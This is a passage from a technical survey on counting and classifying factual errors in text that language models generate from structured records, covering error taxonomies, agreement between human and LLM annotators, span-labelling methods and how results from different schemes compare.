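| Whether each word is part of an error | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Number of errors in each text | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Average number of errors for each kind of record | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Agreement improves at each step because random differences between annotators cancel out in an average. In Llama 2's description of Driven Brands, for example, the human annotator marked the list of brands as not checkable but didn't mark the founding year or the head office. GPT-4 marked the founding year and the head office but not the list of brands. Both found insertions in the text, but they marked none of the same ones.

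These results justify comparing averages, such as the finding that forecasts have more errors than Wikidata descriptions, but not treating a single mark as proof that a particular phrase is wrong. The totals can also differ even when correlations are high. GPT-4 found about twice as many incorrect facts as people did in Zephyr's texts (2.84 against 1.44), despite the correlation of 0.93 across kinds of record.

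### Newer models

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to apply the same four labels to texts that newer models wrote from the same test records. Each cell gives the number of incorrect facts per text, then the number of uncheckable ones.

| Text | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
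| Weather forecast | 0.34 / 0.32 | 1.70 / 0.35 | 3.57 / 1.00 |
| Chart caption | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.68 / 0.05 | 0.74 / 0.04 |
| Hockey report | 0.01 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.54 | 0.13 / 0.14 |
| Phone description | 0.01 / 1.04 | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.07 / 0.34 |
| Wikidata description | 0.00 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.39 | 0.04 / 0.48 |

Averaged over the five kinds of record, GPT-4.1 made 0.11 incorrect and 0.40 uncheckable claims per text. The paper's summary gives 0.14 and 0.47, which are the averages without Wikidata. Insertions made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's errors. The two open models contradicted their records more often than they added to them, but most of those contradictions were in weather forecasts.

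When describing phones, all three models rarely contradicted the record, and each inserted facts more than four times as often. GPT-4.1 inserted something in 57% of its phone descriptions. In describing the Arven 5, for example, it would be much more likely to invent a titanium frame than to get the display size wrong.

GPT-4.1 is also a counterexample to the idea that models add more facts when describing simple records. By Song and colleagues' count, the Wikidata records averaged 122 tokens and the phone records 1,280, yet GPT-4.1 inserted nearly nine times as many facts per text for the phones. Longer descriptions probably don't explain the whole difference. GPT-4.1's phone descriptions would have to be nearly nine times as long as its Wikidata descriptions for the rates per token to be equal, and Qwen3 32B's were only about five times as long. Qwen3 fits the idea better, with about 1.1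 insertions per 100 tokens for Wikidata and 0.2 for phones.

The insertion counts depend heavily on the judge. In Qwen3's phone descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro found an average of 0.03 uncheckable claims per description, while GPT-5.1 found 0.42. Across all five kinds of record, Gemini found fewer uncheckable claims and more incorrect ones than GPT-5.1 did. GPT-4.1's figure of 1.04 comes from GPT-5.1's labels alone, so it may well be too high. The near absence of contradictions in phone descriptions is a more reliable result, because both judges found it for Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

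Three of the researchers also labelled 240 texts by hand. They agreed moderately on how many incorrect and uncheckable claims each text had (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 and 0.53), but their agreement on misleading claims was close to chance (0.03). Their agreement on each model's average number of misleading claims was no better (−0.07). Published counts of misleading claims therefore carry very little information, even as averages.

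Training can change the mix of errors as well as the total. Song and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on descriptions written by a larger model trained on WebNLG. In their best version overall, incorrect claims fell from 1.54 to 0.90 per text and uncheckable ones from 0.53 to 0.05. Wang and colleagues' full training instead removed most contradictions but few insertions. Saying less does not seem to explain the improvement. GPT-5.1 also rated how much of the important content each text covered, and the best trained models scored higher than the untrained one on every kind of record except weather.

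### Other recent counts

Kochelka and colleagues report the share of texts with each type of error for newer open models describing knowledge-graph facts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. They group the texts by whether the model took the record to be factual, fictional or counterfactual. The table gives the range across those three groups for the two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, according to two LLM judges.

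| Error | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported information | 0.6–0.7% | 3.2–10.7% |
| Missing fact | 0.3–0.5% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Wrong relation between the right entities | 0.7–1.3% | 0.6–1.5% |

Kimi is the more credible judge because its faithfulness scores agreed much better with human scores on 108 held-out texts (a weighted kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.35 for DeepSeek). If Kimi's error labels are right, large models rarely make any of these errors on short sets of facts. But Kochelka and colleagues warn that both judges' error labels are less stable than their scores. Their wrong-entity label also covers both added and substituted entities, so the figures don't fully separate insertions from contradictions.

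In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers apply the four labels to statements that Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and a version of DeepSeek R1 wrote about tables. Some tables came from an older benchmark, and others were Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. With the same mix of subjects, the models made fewer errors on the new tables, whereas they should have made more if memory had been helping with the old ones.

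This was partly because the models made simpler claims. On the old tables, they wrote statements that required counting, such as how many episodes had ratings above 16%. On the new ones, they more often repeated a single entry, such as which qualifying group France was in. None of the denominators discussed above corrects for this, because an easy claim counts the same as a hard one.

The models also misread some of the new tables. One wrote that *Bird* had won the most awards of any film at a festival, which is an inserted fact under the definitions used here because the table listed only the awards for *Bird*.

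No one appears to have published counts by error type for the leading commercial models released since GPT-4.1 when they describe tables, knowledge graphs or product records. Kochelka and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 only to judge other models' texts. For product records, the most recent figures seem to be those for GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and they don't include omissions.

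## How reliably do people and models assign the labels?

GPT-5.1 found 14 times as many uncheckable claims in Qwen3's phone descriptions as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although both chose from the same four labels. People also disagree. When two crowdworkers marked the same texts for Kasner and Dušek, their marks on individual words had a correlation of only 0.36.

Annotators can disagree about which words are wrong, or agree on the words but disagree about the type of error. A breakdown by error type depends on both judgments, so it helps to measure agreement on each separately.

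### Comparing two markings of the same text

Thomson and Reiter used kappa to measure agreement on types of error. Kappa needs a fixed list of items that every annotator labels, but span annotators choose which spans to mark. One may mark three spans and another four, with different boundaries.

Suppose that a person and a model mark the description of the Arven 5 as follows (both markings are invented).

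| Person's span | Model's span | Person's label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4-inch (8 characters) | 6.4-inch display (16) | contradicted | contradicted |
| titanium frame (14) | titanium frame (14) | inserted | inserted |
| does not support wireless charging (34) | does not support wireless charging (34) | inserted | contradicted |
| none | the phone its designers are proudest of (39) | none | inserted |

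Kasner and colleagues compare markings like these with precision, recall and F1. Precision is the average, over the model's spans, of the fraction of each span that the person also marked. Recall is the average, over the person's spans, of the fraction that the model also marked. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Soft* F1 counts any overlap between spans, whatever their labels. *Hard* F1 counts an overlap only if the labels match.

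| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.63 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 | 0.77 |
| Hard | (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.38 | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 | 0.48 |

The gap of 0.29 comes entirely from the wireless-charging claim, where the two annotators marked identical words and chose different labels.

These averages give every span equal weight. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, instead pool the characters of all the spans, so longer spans count for more. On the same two markings, their method gives a soft F1 of 0.70 and a hard F1 of 0.28. The hard score is so low because the disputed claim is long. F1 scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each was calculated.

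F1 also doesn't correct for chance agreement. The person marked 56 of the description's 168 characters. An annotator who marked the whole text as one error would have a precision of 56/168, or 0.33, and a recall of 1, for a soft F1 of 0.50.

The gamma score (γ) corrects for this. It first pairs up the two annotators' spans in the way that fits best. It then adds up the "disorder" that remains, which grows with the distance between paired spans and with differences in their labels, and compares the total with what chance would produce:

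γ = 1 − (observed disorder / disorder expected by chance)

A γ of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. Unlike F1, γ gives some credit for a near miss. If one annotator marked "does not support" and the other marked "wireless charging", F1 would treat the two spans as unrelated, though both annotators probably meant the same error.

However, γ is undefined for a text in which one annotator marked nothing, and annotators should find nothing to mark in a good description. For these texts, Kasner and colleagues use a separate score, 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of spans the other annotator marked. The score is 1 if both annotators find no errors, and 0.25 if one finds none and the other finds three.

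### Crowdworkers and six models on the same texts

Kasner and colleagues used these measures to test whether LLMs could replace human span annotators. For the data-to-text task, four models wrote 1,296 texts, averaging 118 words, from new weather, phone and football records. Two of the models, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3.5, were small, which was useful because a test of annotators needs texts with errors.

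The scheme has six labels. *Not checkable* and *misleading* have the same meanings as in Kasner and Dušek's study, and *contradictory* replaces "incorrect". The other three, *incoherent*, *repetitive* and *other*, mostly concern style.

The researchers recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for paid studies. All 230 candidates had English as a first language and a strong record on the site. They completed a tutorial and then marked five texts that the researchers had already annotated. Fifty candidates (22%) qualified by scoring an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' marks, and 45 of them took the job. They annotated 1,200 of the texts, and a second person annotated 475 of these. The researchers annotated the other 96 texts.

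The test was harder to pass than it looks. All seven researchers independently annotated the 12 texts from which the test was drawn, and their agreement with one another averaged an F1 of 0.44 and a γ of 0.40. This suggests that a typical member of the research team could have failed the test if it had been graded against a colleague's annotations. Twelve texts are too few for a precise figure, but agreement was low even though the researchers had written the guidelines and discussed them at length.

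Six LLMs then annotated the 1,200 texts following the same guidelines. DeepSeek-R1 (a 70-billion-parameter version), o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The scores compare each model's annotations with those of the first crowdworker who annotated each text.

| Annotator | Soft F1 | Hard F1 | γ | Marks per text | Texts with no marks |
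|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | | | | 2.5 | 29% |
| o3-mini | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.7 | 7% |

Despite these low scores, o3-mini, Claude and Gemini mostly agreed with a crowdworker at least as well as a second crowdworker did. This suggests that two qualified people probably reached a hard F1 of only about 0.3 with each other. All six models are well behind current ones, so newer models may do better.

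The share of texts counted as faulty depends on who labels them (last column). GPT-4o marked at least one error in 95% of the 1,200 texts, while crowdworkers did so in 71% of the same texts and DeepSeek-R1 in 56%.

GPT-4o and Gemini marked a similar number of spans per text (1.9 and 2.1), but GPT-4o left far fewer texts unmarked. It marked a few spans in nearly every text, which suggests a bias against returning an empty list.

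### What the guidelines changed

Before the main experiment, Kasner and colleagues tried several prompts on 84 texts they had annotated themselves. One prompt kept the short label definitions but dropped the guidelines, which contained an example for each label and a list of hints.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3: hard F1 | Llama 3.3: marks per text | DeepSeek-R1: hard F1 | DeepSeek-R1: marks per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
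| Full guidelines | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| No guidelines | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Guidelines and five annotated examples | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| Guidelines and an instruction to think step by step | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

Without guidelines, both models marked more and agreed less. This makes sense, since most of the hints in the guidelines are about what not to mark, and a model can't guess these conventions from the words "contradictory" and "not checkable". Annotators should ignore subjective statements such as "a lightweight smartphone", accept rounded temperatures as well as exact ones, and skip anything they are unsure of.

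With such a hint, annotators could decide whether "170 g" is an error when the Arven 5's record gives 172 g. They could also decide how to label the wireless-charging claim if the guidelines explained how to read a null value.

Worked examples improved Llama's agreement and reduced DeepSeek's. Step-by-step thinking made Llama's marking worse because the model left real errors unmarked once it had produced some argument in the text's favour. Asking for a reason with each mark made little difference to agreement, though the reasons help people who later check the marks. Kasner and colleagues recommend detailed guidelines and advise against relying on examples.

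### What annotation costs

Labelling a thousand texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. A crowdworker took 129 seconds per text, o3-mini took 22 and Claude took 9. The crowdworkers did not have to give reasons, which would have slowed them down further.

Human annotation cost only 50 cents a text, about a sixtieth of what Thomson and Reiter paid to have a basketball story checked, though those stories were more than twice as long and three people read each one. The LLM is therefore being compared with one quick reading by a qualified stranger, not with the most careful human annotation.

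### The right words with the wrong label

Dividing hard F1 by soft F1 gives a rough estimate of how often a model and a crowdworker chose the same label when they marked the same words. The estimate is 72% for o3-mini, 67% for Claude and about 60% for Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, but only 48% for Llama 3.3.

Kasner and colleagues also tabulate which labels the annotators confused, averaged over the six models, and conclude that the models mostly mix up related categories, such as contradicted and inserted facts. Where people had marked a span as not checkable, the models called it contradictory more often than not checkable, by 52 to 32.

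Models may label an unsupported detail as a contradiction, probably because both can be described as not matching the record. If a phone's record lists a display, a battery and a weight, for example, a model may label a titanium frame as contradicted because the record doesn't include it. Null values are another likely cause. If the wireless-charging field is empty and the text says the phone has no wireless charging, a model may label this a conflict.

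Mislabelling can severely distort a breakdown by error type. If a model labels 52 inserted facts as contradictions for every 32 it labels correctly, it mislabels 62% of them. Suppose a set of descriptions contains 100 inserted facts and 50 contradicted ones, and the model finds all 150 and labels every contradiction correctly. At that rate, it would report 38 inserted facts and 112 contradicted ones.

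| | Inserted | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Number the model reports | 38 | 112 | 150 |

The model's total is exactly right, but its labels show contradictions outnumbering insertions three to one, when insertions actually outnumber contradictions two to one. A developer who trusted this breakdown would work on getting the system to copy values accurately, when its main problem is inventing facts.

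In principle, an evaluator could undo the confusion. Let N be the number of spans with either label, I the true number of inserted facts and I′ the number that the model reports. If the model calls a fraction a of the inserted facts contradicted, and a fraction b of the contradicted facts inserted, then:

I′ = bN + (1 − a − b)I, so I = (I′ − bN) / (1 − a − b)

This correction works well when the confusion is mild. But with a = 0.62 and an assumed b of 0.10, the divisor is only 0.28, so a chance error of 5 spans in the model's count becomes an error of 18 in the corrected count. The correction also requires the fractions to stay the same across different kinds of records, which nobody seems to have shown.

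GPT-4's labels in Kasner and Dušek's study showed the same bias. The two studies share some researchers and use similar guidelines, so they are not fully independent. Still, LLM labels probably understate insertions relative to contradictions, at least for LLMs of GPT-4's generation.

All of this takes the crowdworkers' labels as correct, and some of them are not.

### An audit of the annotators

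Kasner and colleagues found that even the LLM marks they judged correct overlapped little with the crowdworkers' marks. The overlap was 51% of characters if the label was ignored and 24% if it had to match. The crowdworkers missed about half of the text that the models had correctly marked.

The researchers manually checked 216 model annotations, half from data-to-text and half from a separate task in which the models looked for propaganda techniques in news articles. Seven of the researchers divided the annotations among themselves and judged them without knowing which model had made each one. Across both tasks, 49.5% were fully correct. The researchers then checked 108 of the crowdworkers' data-to-text annotations in the same way, and 45% were correct.

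The fairest comparison leaves out the propaganda task.

| Verdict | Models (of 108) | Crowdworkers (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partially correct | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong category | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |

The samples are small enough that each percentage could be off by about nine points in either direction, so the small difference between people and models is little evidence that one is more reliable than the other. The differences among the models are larger, although each model contributed only 18 annotations. Gemini had 12 fully correct, DeepSeek-R1 11, o3-mini 10 and GPT-4o 5. None of o3-mini's annotations were simply incorrect.

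The crowdworkers chose the wrong category at least as often as the models did. Some of the spans that people called not checkable and models called contradictory must therefore have been contradictions, so the 62% used above overestimates the models' mistakes. The size of the overestimate is unclear because the audit doesn't report which labels the annotators should have used.

Better guidelines could prevent some of the models' mistakes, such as marking rounded values as misleading or marking praise like "long-lasting usage" as a factual error. Other mistakes were misreadings, such as a claim that the data had no wind speeds when it did. An annotator who misreads the data this way will label a supported or contradicted claim as not checkable, which is the opposite of the usual confusion. In one case, a model marked a span as an error and explained that the span agreed with the data.

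The researchers audited the same number of model annotations for each of the six labels, so rare labels such as "repetitive" count as much as common ones. The share of correct marks in everyday use could therefore be higher or lower than in the audit. The audit is also limited because only one researcher judged each annotation, and the researchers' agreement with each other on what to mark had been modest.

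### What "gold" labels are worth

Researchers usually call a dataset's human annotations "gold" and score automatic methods by how closely their output matches these annotations. If only about half of the gold marks are correct, a perfect annotator would score badly. Suppose that 45% of the crowdworkers' marks are correct and that they include half of the real errors in the texts (the second figure is invented). An annotator who marked every real error and nothing else would have a recall of about 0.45 and a precision of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.47.

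o3-mini's F1 of 0.33 looks much better against that ceiling than against 1. But an annotator that tends to make the same mistakes as the crowdworkers could also get this score, and F1 can't distinguish such an annotator from a good one. High agreement with noisy labels would therefore be a warning sign.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper asked whether the task is meaningful when accuracy is so low. Kasner and colleagues reply that marks on specific words, with reasons, are useful enough to outweigh the extra noise. That seems right for someone editing a product description, who can check each mark and dismiss the bad ones in seconds. It is less convincing for someone counting errors by type, because nobody rechecks the individual marks. Averaging removes random noise, as the previous study's correlations by kind of record showed, but not a consistent preference for one label over another.

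Kasner and colleagues sensibly recommend having experts annotate a sample and checking the LLM against it before trusting the rest of its labels. For a breakdown by type, the sample needs enough contradicted and inserted facts to measure how often the LLM confuses them.

### Detectors trained on RAGTruth

In an earlier test of automatic labelling, Niu and colleagues compared prompted models with a 13-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on human-labelled training data from the RAGTruth corpus. On data-to-text responses, prompted GPT-4-turbo reached a span-level F1 of 28.2 (on a scale of 0 to 100), while the much smaller fine-tuned model reached 53.5.

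The advantage of fine-tuned models, which looked like strong evidence for fine-tuning in 2024, must come partly from learning the annotators' conventions, such as the rule on null values. These models are trained on thousands of the annotators' decisions, while a prompted model has only a description of the rules.

Missing labels may also have lowered the score of the prompted model, GPT-4-turbo. If it found some of the spans that Yu and colleagues later added to the test set, the original labels counted them as false alarms. A model trained on the original labels would have learned not to flag similar spans.

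The detectors also found evident errors more often than subtle ones. If a system improves until its remaining errors are mostly subtle, detectors like these will overstate the improvement.

### Newer models and professional annotators

The most thorough recent comparison comes from machine translation, where annotators have marked error spans for years. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. One of its datasets has three independent rounds of human annotation for English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations.

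Several of its categories resemble those used for records. A mistranslation is something like a contradicted fact, an addition is like an inserted one, and an omission is source text that the translation leaves out. The table gives F1 scores. In the first row, a single shared character counts as a match, whatever the category, which is more lenient than soft F1. The other rows require the same category.

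| Spans compared | Two human rounds | Model and human |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In nearly every category, people agreed with one another more than models agreed with people. The models came closest on mistranslations, the most common category, and did worse on additions. Three of the four models scored 0.15 or less on omissions, and only Gemini came near the human score. Agreement on rare categories was very low for both people and models, which is a reason not to give a scheme two dozen labels.

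Almaghout and colleagues report an even wider gap at the WMT25 translation competition, where the best automatic raters reached a character-level F1 of 9–13% and human annotators reached 47%.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that LLMs match crowdworkers on data-to-text, but both the tasks and the annotators differ. Kasner and colleagues' propaganda task also suggests that the choice of annotators matters, since the experts who built that dataset had agreed with a γ of 0.31 and the best LLM reached 0.20. Whether an LLM is as good as a human annotator depends heavily on which humans it is compared with, and 50-cent annotations are easy to match.

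Annotators can also start from a model's marks. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators who did this recorded 1.6 errors per passage, compared with 0.5 when they started without marks. The annotators may have caught errors they would otherwise have missed, as the study concluded, but they might also have accepted some of the model's false alarms. Anyone who uses this method should check for that.

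### Getting a model to mark the right words

Models and people sometimes disagree only because the model gives the wrong location for an error. An LLM produces text and has no built-in way to point to part of its input. When Almaghout and colleagues asked models for the start and end positions of each error, at least 80% of the positions did not match the words that the same model had quoted.

Semin and colleagues sort the ways around this problem into three families. To mark "titanium frame", a model could do any of the following.

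| Strategy | What the model writes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | the whole description again, with tags around the two words | it changes something while copying |
| Indexing | characters 70 to 83 | it miscounts |
| Matching | the words "titanium frame", which a program then finds in the text | the quotation is inexact, or the words occur twice |

Copying errors are common because models tend to tidy up the text they copy. If the model quotes "6.4-inch display" as "6.4 inch display", a simple search of the Arven 5 text finds nothing. If it quotes "has a", the search finds two matches, and the program has no way to choose the right one.

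Semin and colleagues tested the strategies with four open models on named entities (people, places and organisations), grammatical errors, translation errors and an artificial task of finding word patterns. Indexing was the worst by far. With Llama 3.3 70B, it reached a hard F1 of 27.7 on named entities, compared with 82.8 for tagging. Inserting position numbers into the input text raised the indexing score to 70.0 but made the text harder for a model to process.

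Matching did about as well as tagging on named entities, and it usually needs much less output because the model doesn't have to repeat the whole text. It was less reliable when words were repeated. On the pattern task, Llama scored 48.5 with plain matching and 86.5 when it also stated which occurrence it meant. In a larger comparison of seven models, *Span Labeling with Decoder-Only Large Language Models* (Semin, 2026) found that no single method was best for every task.

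For inexact quotations, Semin and colleagues propose a method called LogitMatch, which restricts what the model can write:

1. The model writes its answer freely until it reaches the field for the quoted words.
2. The first token of the quotation has to be one that occurs in the input text.
3. Each later token has to continue the text from that point, or else close the quotation.

A quotation produced with LogitMatch is always an exact piece of the input. The method helped most where the input had unusual spacing, such as "Saint - Gaudens", which models otherwise correct to "Saint-Gaudens". It requires control over how the model picks each token, so it only works with models the evaluator runs locally. It also can't stop a model from quoting the wrong passage.

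Marking the wrong passages is the larger problem when models label errors. No combination of model and strategy scored much above 14 on translation errors, but the same models scored between 73 and 89 on named entities with tagging, so they could mark spans well enough when it was clear what to mark.

None of the four tasks used structured records, but the earlier data-to-text results suggest the same thing. Kasner and Dušek relied on matching, which failed for only about 2% of GPT-4's reports. Exact quotation would have recovered at most that 2%, and it would not have helped GPT-4 decide whether an invented detail contradicts the record or only adds to it.

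## Can error counts from different schemes be compared?

Two research teams could report different error counts for the same description even if neither mislabelled a claim, because they might use different labels, check claims against different evidence or count in different units. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that scores from two hallucination benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough in what they treat as an error and in their labels, units of annotation, metrics and texts. They are writing about hallucination detectors, but the same conditions apply to error counts for product descriptions.

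### How the labels correspond

Earlier sections covered all but two of the schemes in the table below. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) labels each fact in a record as correct, incorrect or omitted, and anything that appears only in the text as extra. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme for open-ended answers, which have no record, so annotators check claims against web pages.

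| Scheme | Contradicted | Inserted | Unverifiable | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues (RAGTruth) | evident or subtle conflict | evident or subtle baseless information | same as inserted | no label |
| Kasner and Dušek | incorrect | not checkable | same as inserted | no label |
| Wang and colleagues | factual error | hallucination error | same as inserted | information miss |
| Slot error rate | wrong value | added, for known attributes only | same as inserted | missing |
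| Two-way entailment | hallucination and omission | hallucination | same as inserted | omission |
| Huidrom and colleagues | addition and omission | addition | same as inserted | omission |
| Efimov-Zhang and colleagues (XQDT) | incorrect | extra | same as inserted | omitted |
| Xu and colleagues (HAD) | contradiction with input content | baseless information | baseless information, fabricated entity or fictional attribution | information omission |
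| Thomson and Reiter | number, name or word error | the same labels if false, none if true | not checkable | no label |
| Mishra and colleagues | entity, relation or contradictory | the same labels if false, none if true | invented, subjective or unverifiable | no label |

The last two schemes have no separate label for inserted facts, because annotators check claims against real-world facts instead of the record.

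Four of the ten schemes have no label for omissions, and new schemes still lack one. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) sorts outputs into faithful text, entity substitution, topic drift or prompt leakage, and other unsupported content. A description that gave only the battery capacity would presumably count as faithful.

Two schemes can also use the same label for different things. Kasner and Dušek use "not checkable" for a claim that can't be confirmed or refuted from the record, while Thomson and Reiter use it for a claim that an annotator can't settle even with internet access. Schemes that check only the record also treat praise differently. Song and colleagues gave their judge an example in which the word "popular" is not checkable, but Kasner and colleagues told annotators to ignore subjective remarks such as "a lightweight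 smartphone".

### The phone text under nine schemes

We can see how much these differences matter by scoring the text about the Arven 5 under nine schemes. The record and the instruction to mention every field that has a value stay the same. Two of the schemes check claims against the world, so for those we also assume that the phone really has a 6.1-inch display, a titanium frame and wireless charging, and that nobody outside the company knows which phone its designers are proudest of.

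| Scheme | Labels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, with the record as the reference world | 1 false | 1 |
| Thomson and Reiter | 1 number, 1 word, 1 not checkable | 3 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 1 entity, 1 contradictory, 1 unverifiable | 3 |
| RAGTruth | 1 conflict, 3 baseless | 4 |
| Slot error rate, from a script | 1 wrong value, 1 added, 3 missing | 5 |
| Two-way entailment | 1 hallucination, 4 omissions | 5 |
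| XQDT | 1 incorrect, 3 extra, 3 omitted | 7 |
| HAD | 1 contradiction, 3 baseless, 3 omissions | 7 |
| Huidrom and colleagues, counting each fact once | 4 additions, 4 omissions | 8 |

The same text has between one and eight errors, depending on the scheme. The most common type of error can also change. Unsupported claims outnumber contradictions three to one under RAGTruth's labels, which suggests that the model invents things, but under Thomson and Reiter's, false claims outnumber uncheckable ones two to one, which suggests that it gets facts wrong.

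The totals for the two world-based schemes also depend on the phone's actual features. They would rise to four if the frame were aluminium, and fall to two if the frame were titanium and the phone lacked wireless charging.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also turn their labels into two scores:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

The phone text scores 1/5 on both precision and recall. The paper's own example is a record of five facts about Marie Curie. The text gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw, leaves out the year of her death, and adds that she moved to Paris and had a husband named Pierre. It states six facts, three of which match the record, so precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/5. Both additions are true, so annotators who checked the text against the world and ignored omissions would mark only Krakow as an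 error.

### Errors in open-ended answers

Mishra and colleagues divide errors into six types, which they illustrate with claims about the footballer Lionel Messi.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | changing one name, date or other entity corrects the sentence | born on June 12 (it was June 24) |
| Relation | a wrong verb, preposition or adjective | Messi acquired the club PSG |
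| Contradictory | the whole statement is false, and no small edit repairs it | never captain of Argentina |
| Invented | an entity that does not exist | his famous airplane kick |
| Subjective | an opinion without universal validity | the best player in the world |
| Unverifiable | a factual claim that no retrieved web page supports or contradicts | he enjoys singing for his family |

The boundaries are unclear even among the first three types. Deleting "never" would correct the claim about the captaincy, so it is an odd example of an error that small edits can't repair. The rescoring table follows this example by labelling "does not support wireless charging" as contradictory, but the label "relation" would be just as defensible.

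Twenty students annotated 600 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, with two students for each answer. They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence had an error, but only 60.3% on the exact type.

"Invented" is the easiest label to misread. In this taxonomy, it applies only when the text names something that doesn't exist, such as a "Helion glass" screen when there is no such material. In ordinary English, a model that gives the Arven 5 a titanium frame without any basis has also invented something. Titanium exists, however, so the taxonomy labels that claim true, an entity error or unverifiable, depending on what the web pages contain.

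A scheme that labels a fact as invented if it describes something that doesn't exist also fails on fictional records. The Arven 5 phone doesn't exist, so a strict annotator could mark every sentence about it as invented, including one that gives the same battery capacity as the record.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers image descriptions, uses "invention" in the other sense, for anything not in the image. A dog is an invention if the photograph has no dog in it, even though dogs exist. Mishra and colleagues classed about 14% of all errors as "invented", and this figure can't be compared with a count of inventions under the image scheme or of inserted facts in a description of a record.

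Deng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PFME*, object that the six types are subjective and lack standard criteria, especially the last three. Their own criteria first ask whether evidence can settle a claim, and then whether a small edit can correct it. Invented, subjective and unverifiable claims all fail both tests, so Deng and colleagues separate them with further cues:

- Invented claims involve something impossible or an entity that doesn't exist, even in known fiction.
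- Subjective claims contain emotional adjectives, superlatives or expressions of totality, and the opinion must be the model's own.
- Unverifiable claims lack substantial evidence and often involve speculation or private matters.

The objection is reasonable, but these criteria don't fully answer it. "The phone its designers are proudest of" could be labelled "subjective" because it contains a superlative, or "unverifiable" because the feeling belongs to the designers, not the model. The definition of "invented" also contradicts itself. Deng and colleagues define such claims as ones that evidence can't refute, but they include claims that violate historical facts or the laws of physics, which evidence can refute.

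The choice of label matters in practice because their system deletes invented claims but only attaches a warning to subjective and unverifiable ones. They tested it on 500 examples from Mishra and colleagues' synthetic training data, where it matched the existing labels better than a prompted ChatGPT did. This test doesn't show whether people would agree more often under the new criteria.

### Is an omission a hallucination?

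In the HAD taxonomy, "information omission" is a type of hallucination. Xu and colleagues apply it to data-to-text writing, among other tasks, and mark the omitted span in the input. In one example, a model has to rewrite "Sophie was exhausted after a long day at school" from another character's point of view. It writes "Tom found Sophie exhausted", and the marked span is "after a long day at school".

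The argument for this label starts from their definition of a hallucination as output that seems credible but is false or unfaithful to the input. A fluent description of the Arven 5 that leaves out the weight may still seem complete to a reader. An omission can also be as harmful as a false statement. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination, one of which included missing information in its definition because a gap could lead to errors in medical treatment. Similarly, *VIGIL* (2026) counts an image model's failure to draw a required object as a hallucination.

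The argument against counting omissions as hallucinations is that an omission makes no claim. An invented titanium frame gives readers an unfounded belief, but leaving out the weight doesn't make them believe anything about it. The label also depends on the instructions. If the shop made the weight optional, the same text would have one fewer hallucination.

Xu and colleagues trace their omission type to work on machine translation by David Dale and colleagues. But Schmidtová and colleagues quote a definition from that work in which hallucinations and omissions are separate errors.

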